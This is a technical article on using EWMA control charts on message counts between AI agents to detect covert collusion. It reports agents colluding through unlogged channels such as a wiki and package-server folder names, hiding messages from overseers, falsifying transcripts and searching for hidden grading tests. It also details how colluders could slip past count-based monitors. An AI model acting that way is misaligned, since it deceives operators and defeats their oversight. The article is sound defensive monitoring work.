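# Control charts on message counts as an early warning of covert coordination among AI agents

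## Control charts and the problem of covert coordination

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that trigger an alarm when the value crosses them. It is meant to distinguish a process's normal variation from a change in the process itself. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s, and the charts could in principle also be used to monitor groups of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps and with little human direction. Agents in a group send each other messages, and a chart of the number of messages might give an early warning that some of them have begun to work together in a way their operators did not intend.

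A commuter writes down how long the bus ride to work takes each morning. Over a few months the ride averages 30 minutes, and most days fall within a few minutes of that, depending on traffic lights, rain and the queue at each stop. The average is the baseline, and the scatter around it is random variation, which has no single cause worth looking for. The traditional limits lie three standard deviations either side of the baseline. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 3 minutes, the limits are 21 and 39 minutes. A 34-minute ride needs no explanation, but a 45-minute ride crosses the upper limit and gives the commuter reason to look for a particular cause, such as roadworks. If the times follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a ride will cross one of the limits by chance about once in 370 mornings, so some alarms are false. Even a true alarm shows only that something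 has changed, and the commuter still has to find the cause.

Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, sketched the first control chart in a 1924 memorandum. *Interpretable Framework for Sleep Monitoring* (2026), which applies Shewhart's charts to heart and breathing data, recounts that faults in underground telephone lines were expensive. Shewhart set out the method in a 1931 book, and *Bridging the Silos* traces today's quality improvement work in hospitals back to it. A Shewhart chart judges each observation alone, so it can flag a single 45-minute ride but is poor at detecting a lasting three-minute increase, because most of the longer rides still fall inside the limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, which Bourazas, in lecture slides for the University of the Aegean, describes as a running total of deviations from the target, with an alarm when the total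 grows too large. In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average that gives older observations progressively less weight.

The benefit of the EWMA chart's memory depends on the size of the change. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared an EWMA chart with a Shewhart chart, each set to give one false alarm per 500 observations on average. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA chart took an average of 10.9 observations to give an alarm, and the Shewhart chart took 54.6. For the commuter, that is a little over two working weeks against nearly eleven. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for a jump of four standard deviations. Covert coordination that starts with a few extra messages an hour would resemble the small lasting shift, so the EWMA chart is the natural candidate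 for detecting it.

### What covert coordination means

A message here is any communication from one agent to another that leaves a record, such as a line in a chat, a note in a shared file, or a post on a web page that other agents read. The message count is the number of messages in a fixed interval, such as an hour. Covert coordination, or collusion, means agents working together in a way that their operators did not intend and were not told about.

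Published definitions are close to this one, though some are wider. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls any unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. It contrasts this with the older usage in economics and law, where collusion is generally secretive, comes at somebody else's expense and often breaks a rule. It also notes that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems such as trading algorithms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) also defines collusion as undesired cooperation, and lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) quotes the investigators of one real case, who meant agents cooperating for "an advantage on their task" by means their developers had not intended.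 All of these definitions depend on what some human wanted. A message count contains no information about that, so even a perfect chart could only show an operator where to look.

Most traffic between agents is teamwork that the operator set up. Many applications now consist of several copies of a model with different roles, which exchange messages and make decisions together. Some of this teamwork is private but innocent. For *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) built simulated committees to test collusion detectors. They included agents with a private channel and an honest reason to use it, because a detector that responds only to private talk would mistake these agents for colluders.

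Unsanctioned communication is contact over a channel that nobody approved. It happened at least twice in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from OpenAI used a largely dormant German-language wiki as a private message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files on a board of their own. Where agents should have no contact, the expected count is zero, so a single recorded message is a breach and no control chart is needed. A chart is useful where some messaging is normal and the operator wants to detect a sudden excess. Colluders may also not need a new channel, since they can hide their dealings inside messages that the operator allows.

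Agents can also coordinate without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any communication. A chart on message counts can't detect this kind of coordination because there are no messages to count.

### The case for counting

Reading the messages instead of counting them can catch agents that openly agree on a price. But *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) starts from the fact that two agents who share a key, or just a convention, can exchange messages that carry a hidden meaning and still have the same statistical distribution as innocent ones. Language models already had some of this ability in 2024. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment from that year in which GPT-4, without special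 training for the task, passed hidden messages in 26% of attempts while an equally capable overseer monitored it.

In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, three to eight agents discuss a choice for four rounds and then vote, while a hidden subset tries to steer the group towards the option that the evidence does not support. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts when allowed one false alarm per hundred honest discussions. Reading the public record more carefully would have gained little, because the incriminating content was mostly absent from it.

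Another approach is to run a small classifier (a probe) on the model's internal activations, but an overseer may not have access to them. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers submit bids, and some of them may have agreed on who will win each round. The platform's operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models and can see only the agents' messages, their tool calls and the timing of both.

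An operator can count messages even when their text is encrypted or unread, because counting requires only a time, a sender and preferably a recipient. The arithmetic is trivial even for thousands of agents, whereas having a second model read everything costs money for every message. Counting also works regardless of the code colluders use, so inventing a new one gains them nothing if they still have to send additional messages to use it.

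The drawback of a count is that it discards nearly everything that distinguishes one message from another. Ghanem includes the timing of messages and the rate of actions among five kinds of evidence for a detector, and argues that no single kind suffices, because an adversary who suppresses one may still leak information through the others. That seems right for a finished detector. But an early warning only has to prompt a closer look, so a weak signal can be good enough if it takes few resources to monitor and produces few false alarms.

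### The hypothesis and its premises

The hypothesis is that agents must exchange more messages when they begin to collude, so a control chart on their message counts will give an alarm before they do any harm.

A similar method already exists for monitoring people. Sparks and Wilson (2016), in *Monitoring communication outbreaks among an unknown team of actors in dynamic networks*, adapted the EWMA chart from single streams of measurements to the counts of communications between every pair of people in a network. They motivate this with a claim from earlier work that sudden increases in communication in online social networks often signify fraud or collusion, but they do not test that claim. They tried the chart on simulated networks, in which they had planted the outbreaks, and on records of how US senators voted from 1857 to 2015. Their work is evidence that such a chart can find a burst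 of activity in a network, but not that colluders produce such bursts, even when the colluders are human.

A control chart on message counts can give early warning of collusion among AI agents only if the messages are recorded, the count rises when collusion begins, the baseline is otherwise stable, and the alarm comes soon enough to act on.

The operator has a record of the messages only if it logs the channel the agents use. A log of the approved channels between agents would not include a conversation on somebody else's wiki. In a setting like Ghanem's procurement platform, each company may have records of only its own agents' traffic, and the monitor may see only some of the agents.

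The hypothesis depends on the message count rising when agents collude, which is not certain. Agreeing on a plan presumably takes some communication, but colluders could put the plan into messages they would have sent anyway, leaving the total unchanged. They could also begin by talking less. Sparks and Wilson warn that a team may deliberately cut its communication before, say, planning a crime, which lowers a running average so that the later rise starts further below the alarm threshold. They propose a version of the average that cannot fall below its expected value, so that a quiet spell cannot offset a later rise. This does not help when the total stays constant.

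Standard control chart calculations assume a stable baseline, which factories work hard to achieve. The figures from Lucas and Saccucci assume that observations are independent and come from one normal distribution until the shift occurs. Agents get new tasks, colleagues and instructions, any of which may legitimately change how much they communicate. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports a simulation in which ordinary learning from the environment was enough to move a group of agents outside fixed limits repeatedly.

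The same figures give a rough idea of whether the alarm would come in time. If collusion raises the message count by one standard deviation, the average delay of 10.9 observations is about eleven days with daily counts and eleven hours with hourly counts, and agents can do a great deal even in eleven hours. Counting by the minute shortens each interval, but the same extra traffic is then smaller relative to the scatter, so the chart needs more observations to detect it. It also makes false alarms more frequent. At one per 500 intervals, they come about every three weeks with hourly counts and about every eight hours with counts by the minute. These estimates suppose that the factory assumptions hold, which is doubtful for agents.

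As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run an EWMA chart on message counts between AI agents and measured whether it detects collusion, though some work comes close. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe a test that could stop a run as soon as the evidence of collusion is strong enough, but they work from model internals and leave large-scale trials to future work. Mohsin and Rahman built a live alarm, also from model internals. It caught 93% of collusion attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, mostly by detecting which agents had received an instruction to collude. Ghanem's proposal includes message timing, but the experiment has not been run and the results are placeholders. Murtuza analysed the logs of the German wiki after the event, without a control chart.

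The closest work is by Helm and colleagues, who applied control charts to a group of communicating agents. They charted a summary of the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions, not message counts. In their simulation, each agent asks one other agent a set number of questions at every step, so the message count is constant by design, before and after one of the agents turns hostile. The count is also fixed in the public discussions of Mohsin and Rahman's committees, where each agent sends one message per round whether or not anyone is colluding. Neither set of simulations, as it stands, could show a rise in public messages, even if colluding agents would send more when free to choose. A fair test needs agents that can decide how often they write to each other.

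## Turning agent logs into a series of counts

An agent log lists events, each with a time and details of what the agent did. One entry might record that at 14:02:11 agent 7 used a messaging tool to send 310 characters to agent 12. To plot a control chart, the operator has to reduce thousands of these entries to one number per interval. How the operator does this affects which kinds of coordination the chart could detect and how often ordinary work will trigger a false alarm.

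### What counts as a message

The simplest rule is to count uses of the official messaging tool. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) ran teams of up to 16 coding agents on small programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model. A server logged the sender, recipient, size and time of every message. They also logged each file that an agent wrote or read, because an agent can write a shared file once instead of sending many messages, and any number of other agents can read it later.

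When Destefanis and Aste required teams to coordinate through shared files, the message count fell sharply. On one task, about a quarter of these teams sent no messages. Anyone counting only messages would have thought those teams had stopped coordinating. The file record is also incomplete, because it omits files that agents read or wrote through shell commands.

Agents may also communicate through services not designed for messages. The OpenAI agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated created folders on a server for software packages and used the folder names as messages. That server's log would record these messages as new folders, so an operator has to count writes of any kind to any service that several agents can read. The service must also keep a record of the writes. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* notes that the German wiki keeps only edits of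 more than 64 characters, so some short notes between agents are lost.

When an agent makes an announcement to its team of sixteen, it sends one message and fifteen agents receive it. On a task with sixteen steps, Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight agents sent an average of 47.0 messages, and their teams of sixteen sent 46.8. The larger teams had mostly switched from writing to a named colleague to addressing everyone. If each announcement counts once for every agent that receives it, the totals are about 121 and 522. Counting messages sent seems safer for detecting collusion, because a few routine announcements could outweigh a private conversation in a count of messages received.

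### Who sent it, and to whom

A system-wide count needs only the time of each message. A finer count also needs the sender and preferably the recipient, and many logs lack one or the other. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools record an agent's own model and tool calls extensively, but interactions between agents less consistently. A log can link a message to its sender and recipient only if it preserves both identities and the relationship between them as the message passes from one system to another. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that popular frameworks for building agents use different log formats, which may not record who communicates with whom. When they don't, the operator has to infer it.

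OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has drafted a standard for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the name and ID of the agent that receives a request, and for the conversation the request belongs to. The draft is marked as in development, and the maintained version is in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. An operator can find the agent that made a request by following links from each log entry to the one that triggered it. However, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns in *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* that these links often break where one agent hands over to another, leaving fragments that operators cannot reassemble.

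If ten agents share credentials for a chat service, the service's log shows them as one sender. The total message count is still correct, but the operator cannot tell whether ten agents sent four messages each or two agents sent twenty each. A post on a message board may identify its sender but has no addressee. The operator can log which agents open the page and treat each of them as a recipient, although an agent that opens a page of fifty posts may act on none of them.

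Most of the tools that Wang and colleagues reviewed log activity inside the software that runs the agent, where it is easy to tell which agent is acting. Others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway that every request passes through. Boundary logging can catch activity that the agent's own software does not record, but the operator then has to work out which agent was responsible. The boundary log is probably more important for detecting covert coordination, because agents may be able to tamper with records made closer to them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An operator who uses both kinds of log needs an ID for each message to avoid counting it twice.

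### The interval and the level

Suppose 40 agents together send 400 messages an hour, spread evenly over all senders and recipients. If the messages are independent, the count in any interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the hourly total would have a standard deviation of 20. Real agent traffic is burstier, but the model is good enough to show how the choice of interval and level affects the counts.

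The operator can count messages for the whole system, for each sender, or for each ordered pair of sender and recipient. Each of the 40 agents has 39 possible recipients, so there are 1,560 ordered pairs. The last column of the table covers a case in which three agents begin to collude and send each other 30 extra messages an hour in total, five from each agent to each of the other two.

| Level | Number of series | Mean per hour | Minutes with no message | Hours with no message | Mean per hour with collusion |
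|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 1 | 400 | 0.1% | almost none | 430 |
| Each agent | 40 | 10 | 85% | almost none | 20 (for a colluder) |
| Each ordered pair | 1,560 | 0.26 | 99.6% | 77% | 5.3 (for a colluding pair) |

The system-wide total rises by 1.5 standard deviations, which an EWMA chart would take several hours to detect. Each colluder's own count rises by about three standard deviations. A colluding pair goes from about one message every four hours to more than five an hour, which would be obvious on a chart of that pair. But the operator does not know which pair to watch, and watching all of them produces many false alarms. If each series gave one false alarm per 500 hours on average, the 40 agent charts would together give one every 12 or 13 hours, and the 1,560 pair charts about three every hour. Methods that search over groups of agents are designed to keep the sensitivity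 of pair counts with fewer false alarms.

Counting messages separately for each channel, such as the chat tool, the shared files and the package server, adds only a few series. This is probably worth doing at any scale, because 30 extra messages are easier to detect on a channel that normally carries 20 than in a total of 400.

The table also shows that with counts by the minute, 85% of an agent's counts are zero. A chart designed for the normal distribution works badly on a series of mostly zeros with an occasional one. Long intervals delay the alarm, since a count is complete only when its interval ends. If colluders start at a random moment, the first hourly count that includes them is complete half an hour later on average, and the first daily count twelve hours later.

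Zhao, Driscoll and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of temporal aggregation level in social network monitoring*, measured this trade-off in simulated networks of people. In one set of simulations, 20 people formed two groups of ten, and communication within one group suddenly rose by half. The monitor had 20 time periods to detect the change, using counts summed over 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 periods. Summing over five periods instead of two raised the detection rate by as much as 50 percentage points, because the extra messages accumulated while the random variation partly averaged out. Summing over all 20 was generally worse than summing over ten, because the monitor then had only one chance to raise an alarm. Their monitor compared each count with a moving window of recent counts. An EWMA chart already pools information across intervals, so it would probably gain less from longer ones.

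Zhao and colleagues also tried recording only whether each pair had been in contact, instead of how often. Detection fell to nearly zero in the same networks, because almost every pair was in contact in every period. Woodall, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had expected such a loss in *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring*, where they also warn that discarding the direction of messages can lose a lot of information. An operator should therefore store the full counts in both directions, even if the chart uses only their sum.

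For pairs that rarely communicate, an alternative is to chart the time between consecutive messages. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that counting always delays detection because counts must accumulate, whereas a chart of the gaps can signal a change as soon as a message arrives.

### Adjusting for the number of agents

Suppose the operator now doubles the group to 80 agents, which send 800 messages an hour. That is 20 standard deviations above the old mean, so a chart of the raw count would give an alarm immediately, even though each agent still sends 10 messages an hour and nothing suspicious has happened. Woodall and colleagues note that people joining or leaving a network can trigger such signals. The usual remedy is to divide the count by exposure, a measure of how much opportunity there was for messages, such as the number of agents running. Agent-hours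 are better if some agents run for only part of the interval. The chart's limits must also change, because an average over more agents varies less. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of the hourly rate per agent is 0.50 messages with 40 agents and 0.35 with 80.

Dividing by the number of agents assumes that each agent sends about the same number of messages whatever the size of the group. That is plausible if each agent works with a few fixed partners. If every agent writes to every other, traffic grows with the number of ordered pairs, which is n(n − 1) for n agents. Doubling the group from 40 to 80 raises the number of pairs from 1,560 to 6,320. At the old rate per pair, the 80 agents would send about 1,620 messages an hour, or about 20 each, twice as many as before, and a chart of messages per agent would give a false alarm. Dividing by pairs is just as risky when agents have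 fixed partners. The rate per pair would then roughly halve as the group doubled, and colluders could send hundreds of extra messages before the rate returned to its old level.

Destefanis and Aste's results suggest that neither divisor is reliable. In one of their tasks, each agent held part of a shared specification. In another, a chain of sixteen steps was divided among the agents. The rates below are calculated from their average message counts.

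| Task | Agents | Messages per run | Per agent | Per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared specification | 2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Shared specification | 4 | 28.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Shared specification | 8 | 71.3 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Sixteen-step chain | 4 | 21.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Sixteen-step chain | 8 | 47.0 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Sixteen-step chain | 16 | 46.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

On the chain, the rate per agent is nearly constant only between four and eight agents, and it halves at sixteen, when the teams switch to announcements. A more flexible approach is to assume that the expected count is proportional to the number of agents, n, raised to a power b, where b is 1 for fixed partners and close to 2 when everyone writes to everyone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) estimated a power of 1.724, but for the agents' reasoning turns, not their messages. On the sixteen-step chain, b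 was zero between eight and sixteen agents. On the shared-specification task, two collections of runs with the same model and prompts gave incompatible growth rates. An operator would have to estimate b from its own logs for each kind of task, and check it again whenever the group grows beyond the sizes in those logs.

Message counts can also be divided by the number of tasks, but agents without a task may still send many messages. In Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams on the shared specification, four agents held no part of it, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

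The number of active agents used as the divisor should come from a record that messaging does not affect, such as the list of agents running. Counting only the agents that sent a message in the interval can hide new collusion. Suppose 20 of 40 running agents send 400 messages, a rate of 20 per sender. If 10 of the silent agents then begin to collude and send 10 messages each, the total rises to 500 but the rate falls to about 17 per sender.

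### Which count to chart

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends measuring message rates between agents, how often workflows run, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate. It tells operators to collect these figures during normal operation before they turn on automatic anomaly detection, and to set alerts for unexpected communication paths. It leaves operators to choose the counting interval and what to divide the counts by.

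The total number of messages is the easiest count to collect, and the only one available when senders are unknown, but it rises whenever the operator adds agents or work. Messages per active agent is the better default for a group that changes size, but averaging over the whole group still dilutes the extra messages from a few colluders. In the example of three colluders among 40 agents, the average rises only from 10 to 10.75.

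The number of pairs in contact for the first time is more specific. Three agents that had never communicated would add at most six new ordered pairs when they began to collude, and would add them only once. This count therefore jumps and falls back, so a Shewhart chart may suit it better than an EWMA chart. New teams also make many innocent first contacts. In one collection of runs on the shared-specification task, 90% of the pairs that would ever be in contact had appeared about a fifth of the way through the messaging. In the other collection, eight-agent teams took until about three-fifths of the way through to reach 90%. The operator would therefore need to compare each team with others at the same stage of their work. Announcements create no pairs, and 12 of the 20 sixteen-agent teams that were free to choose how to coordinate sent only announcements.

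Writes to channels where agents should write nothing can be counted without a divisor. People had edited the German wiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so even a handful of edits by agents would have stood out to an operator logging them. But a breach is not necessarily collusion, since agents also break rules without coordinating. In 244 further runs, Destefanis and Aste replaced the hidden tests that graded the agents' work with decoys. Agents went looking for the tests in four-fifths of those runs, although no prompt had mentioned them. They were trying to read rather than write, but an operator who counted every forbidden access would have had an alarm in most runs, whether or not the agents were working together.

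## How an EWMA chart on message counts works

Suppose an operator counts the messages on one channel every hour, and the agents that use it normally send an average of 20 an hour, the baseline mean μ0. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation, σ, is √20, or about 4.47, so hourly counts of 16 and 25 are both unremarkable. Then some of the agents begin to collude, and their extra messages raise the mean to 25, the shifted mean μ1. One count of 25 is almost no evidence of a change, but a day of counts averaging 25 would be very strong evidence, and an EWMA chart accumulates this evidence hour by hour.

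Real agent traffic is burstier than the traffic in this example, so the chart would perform worse on it. *Control charts*, from Senegal's standards body ASN, describes EWMA charts as worthwhile where production is slow, where detecting a small or moderate shift is vital, and where there are safety risks. The last two conditions plausibly apply to monitoring agents for collusion.

### The running average

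The chart plots a running average, z. At the end of each hour t, the operator updates it with the newest count, x:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The average usually starts at the baseline mean. The smoothing weight, λ, is the share of each new average that comes from the newest count. With λ = 0.1, the average moves a tenth of the way from its old value to the new count, so a count of 30 after an average of 20 gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.

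When λ is 0.1, each count loses a tenth of its remaining weight every hour. The newest count has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The latest seven counts together have just over half of the total weight, and counts more than a day old have about 8%. If λ is 1, the average equals the latest count, and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart of the individual counts.

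The purpose of averaging is to reduce random variation. When the counts are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The squared weights form a geometric series, which gives the variance of the EWMA after t hours:

σ² × λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]

The term in square brackets approaches 1 as the effect of the fixed starting value fades, so the long-run variance is σ²λ/(2 − λ). With λ = 0.1 this is σ²/19, which means the EWMA varies as much as a plain average of 19 hourly counts. Its standard deviation in the example is 4.47/√19, or 1.03 messages.

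### The limits

The control limits lie L of these long-run standard deviations either side of the baseline:

μ0 ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

With L = 2.7, each limit is 2.7 × 1.026 = 2.77 messages from the baseline, so the limits are 17.2 and 22.8. About a quarter of ordinary hourly counts are above 22.8, but the chart gives an alarm only when the average crosses a limit.

*Poisson EWMA Control Charts* (Borror, Champ and Rigdon, 1998) introduced the version of the chart for Poisson counts. It is simpler than the version for normally distributed measurements because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the operator has to estimate only μ0. But a small error in that estimate can greatly change the false alarm rate. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (Weiß, 2023) simulated a chart with λ = 0.1 and a baseline of 5. It gave a false alarm every 371 observations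 on average when the true mean was 5, but an alarm every 185 when the true mean was 5.25. That shift in the mean is 0.11 standard deviations, which is half a message an hour in the example with a baseline of 20. An operator who estimated that baseline from 80 hours of counts would have a standard error of the same size.

An operator who is looking only for extra messages can drop the lower limit. This removes the false alarms from low counts and hardly affects the time to detect a rise. With both limits, L = 2.7 gives roughly one false alarm per 370 hours. With only the upper limit, a rough calculation gives one per 600 hours or a little more. The interval doesn't quite double because a Poisson distribution has a longer tail above its mean than below it, so most of the false alarms were at the upper limit. Reducing L to about 2.5 would then bring the false alarms back to about one per 370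 hours and detect a rise slightly sooner. The lower limit may still be worth keeping, because a fall in traffic could mean that agents have moved their conversation to a channel that nobody logs.

The long tail also affects charts with both limits. In Weiß's simulations with a baseline of 2, the chart took 106 observations on average to give an alarm after a rise of 0.25, and 253 after a fall of 0.25. The usual correction is to put the upper limit further from the baseline than the lower one. Knoth's documentation, *Compute steady-state ARLs of Poisson EWMA control charts*, gives an example with a baseline of 20 and λ = 0.27, in which the lower limit is 3.09 standard deviations away and the upper limit 3.49.

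The long-run limits are too wide in the first few hours, when the EWMA is still close to its starting value. After one hour its standard deviation is 0.45 messages, so a limit based on the exact variance would be 21.2 instead of 22.8. By the tenth hour the exact limit is 22.6. Agents that collude from the start could benefit from this gap. Lucas and Saccucci recommend starting the average halfway between the baseline and the upper limit, and starting a second average halfway between the baseline and the lower limit if the operator also wants to detect falls. In their calculations for λ = 0.1, this head start reduced the average time to detect an immediate shift of one standard deviation from 10.3 observations to 6.9. It also made false alarms slightly more frequent, at one every 468 observations instead of every 500.

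### From a rise in traffic to an alarm

The table follows the chart for twelve hours. The counts are invented, and the mean rises from 20 to 25 after the fourth hour.

| Hour | True mean | Message count (invented) | EWMA | Above 22.77? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19.80 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 23 | 20.12 | No |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | 20.21 | No |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 19.89 | No |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | 20.60 | No |
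| 6 | 25 | 22 | 20.74 | No |
| 7 | 25 | 29 | 21.56 | No |
| 8 | 25 | 24 | 21.81 | No |
| 9 | 25 | 19 | 21.53 | No |
| 10 | 25 | 28 | 22.17 | No |
| 11 | 25 | 25 | 22.46 | No |
| 12 | 25 | 30 | 23.21 | Alarm |

The alarm comes in the eighth hour after the change, although no single count is extraordinary. The highest is 30, which a Poisson process with a mean of 20 reaches or exceeds about once every two days.

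The eighth hour is also when the EWMA's expected value crosses the limit. If the EWMA is at 20 when the mean rises to 25, its expected value t hours later is 20 + 5(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is 22.61 after seven hours and 22.85 after eight. The actual alarm may come earlier or later, but the average delay is usually close to the crossing time. For normally distributed data with λ = 0.1 and a shift of one standard deviation, the expected value crosses Lucas and Saccucci's limit at the tenth observation, and they calculated an average delay of 10.3 observations.

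A Shewhart chart with the traditional three-standard-deviation limit gives an alarm when a single count exceeds 20 + 3 × 4.47 = 33.4, so the lowest count that triggers it is 34. When the mean is 20, the probability of an alarm is 0.27% each hour, or about one every 372 hours. When the mean is 25, the probability is 5.0%, so the average delay is 20 hours. The same calculation for other increases in the mean gives the following results.

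| Mean after the change | Hour in which the expected EWMA crosses 22.77 | Average delay of the Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | never | 181 hours |
| 25 | 8th | 20 hours |
| 30 | 4th | 3.9 hours |
| 40 | 2nd | 1.2 hours |

If the mean rises only to 21, the expected EWMA settles at 21 and never reaches the limit. The chart still gives an alarm eventually, because random variation has to push the EWMA only 1.77 messages above its expected value, instead of 2.77 before the rise. Lucas and Saccucci's figures for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation suggest this would take very roughly a hundred hours. For a rise to 30, the EWMA and Shewhart charts are about equally fast. If traffic doubles, the Shewhart chart is faster, because one hour's count is already strong evidence of a change, and averaging it with older counts weakens that evidence.

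The delay also depends on where the EWMA is when collusion begins. If a quiet spell has taken it down to 18, a rise in the message count to 25 would take eleven hours to bring the EWMA's expected value over the limit, instead of eight. Sparks and Wilson's version never falls below the expected count, which avoids the extra delay. But it also spends more time close to the upper limit, so the operator has to raise the limit to keep the same rate of false alarms.

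### Calculating the average run length

The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of intervals until an alarm. While the process is in-control, meaning nothing has changed, the ARL is the average time to a false alarm and should be long. After a change, it is the average detection delay and should be short. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring of deployed language models in the same terms. The operator computes a score after each interaction and raises an alarm the first time a statistic based on the scores exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent.

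For a Shewhart chart, the ARL is one divided by the probability of an alarm in each interval. This formula doesn't work for an EWMA chart, because the probability of an alarm in the next hour depends on the current average. If the EWMA in the example is at 20, only a count of 48 or more would trigger an immediate alarm, and such a count is practically impossible with a mean of 20. If the EWMA is at 22, a count of 30 is enough. The probability of at least 30 messages is 2.2% when the mean is 20 and 18% when it is 25.

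Roberts had to estimate the ARLs of the first EWMA charts by simulation. The usual method now is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Its steps are:

1. Divide the range between the limits into narrow slices, and treat the EWMA as being at the midpoint of whichever slice it is in.
2. For each slice, use the Poisson distribution to calculate the probability that the next count takes the EWMA to each of the other slices, keeps it where it is, or takes it past a limit.
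3. Write an equation for each slice. The expected number of hours to an alarm from that slice is 1, for the coming hour, plus the expected number from each possible next slice multiplied by the probability of moving there. An alarm contributes nothing further.
4. Solve the equations together. The solution for the slice that contains the starting value is the ARL.

If the matrix R contains the probabilities of moving between slices, the ARLs are the row sums of (I − R)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A Shewhart chart needs only one slice, so the formula reduces to 1/0.0027, or about 370. To get the detection delay, the operator repeats the calculation with the shifted mean and the same limits.

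Lucas and Saccucci used between 51 and 83 slices and extrapolated to infinitely many, because the results converge slowly when λ is small. Borror and colleagues applied the method to Poisson counts and published graphs that give the upper limit for a chosen in-control ARL. Knoth has since written an R function for the calculation, which uses 101 slices by default and offers both Borror and colleagues' original method and a more accurate one.

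Simulation is slower but easier to adapt. The operator generates random counts, updates the EWMA until it crosses a limit, records how long that took, and repeats this thousands of times. Weiß used 10,000 repetitions for each setting, which gives a standard error of about 4 intervals, or 1%, when the ARL is 370. With λ = 0.1, Weiß got an in-control ARL of about 370 by setting the limits 0.877 either side of a baseline of 2, and 1.388 either side of a baseline of 5. Both distances are about 2.7 long-run standard deviations, which matches the value of L in the example.

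Calculations of the average detection delay usually assume that the EWMA starts at the baseline and that the change is present from the first observation. Collusion could begin weeks later, but Weiß compared immediate changes with changes after up to 100 observations and found only small differences in the delay.

With an in-control ARL of 370 hours, false alarms come 370 hours apart on average, but the intervals vary widely. Lucas and Saccucci found that the time to a false alarm nearly follows a geometric distribution, which describes the number of attempts until a rare event happens. Half of the false alarms would come within about 256 hours and more than a third within the first week, while about one in fifteen would take more than 1,000 hours. An early alarm therefore doesn't by itself show that the operator set the limits incorrectly.

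The ARL is less useful for agents that work on a job for two days and then stop. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables* deals with the equivalent problem in factories, where a production run may end before the ARL has passed. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) shows that the same Markov chain gives the probability of no alarm during a run of fixed length. For a 48-hour job and an in-control ARL of 370 hours, the probability of a false alarm is about 12%. An operator who starts a hundred such jobs a month would have about twelve false alarms to investigate.

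### Choosing λ and L

Lucas and Saccucci recommend first choosing an acceptable in-control ARL and the size of shift that is most important to detect quickly. Their tables then give the λ and L that detect that shift with the shortest average delay. Finally, the user should check how the chart performs for other shifts, since the real one may be larger or smaller.

If the chart is set to give a false alarm every 500 observations, the best λ is 0.05 for detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation, and about 0.37 for two. For four standard deviations it is above 0.8, which makes the chart nearly a Shewhart chart. The rise from 20 to 25 messages is 1.12 standard deviations, so a λ slightly above 0.15 would be about optimal for it. The example's λ of 0.1 is only very slightly slower to detect this rise, and it detects smaller rises better.

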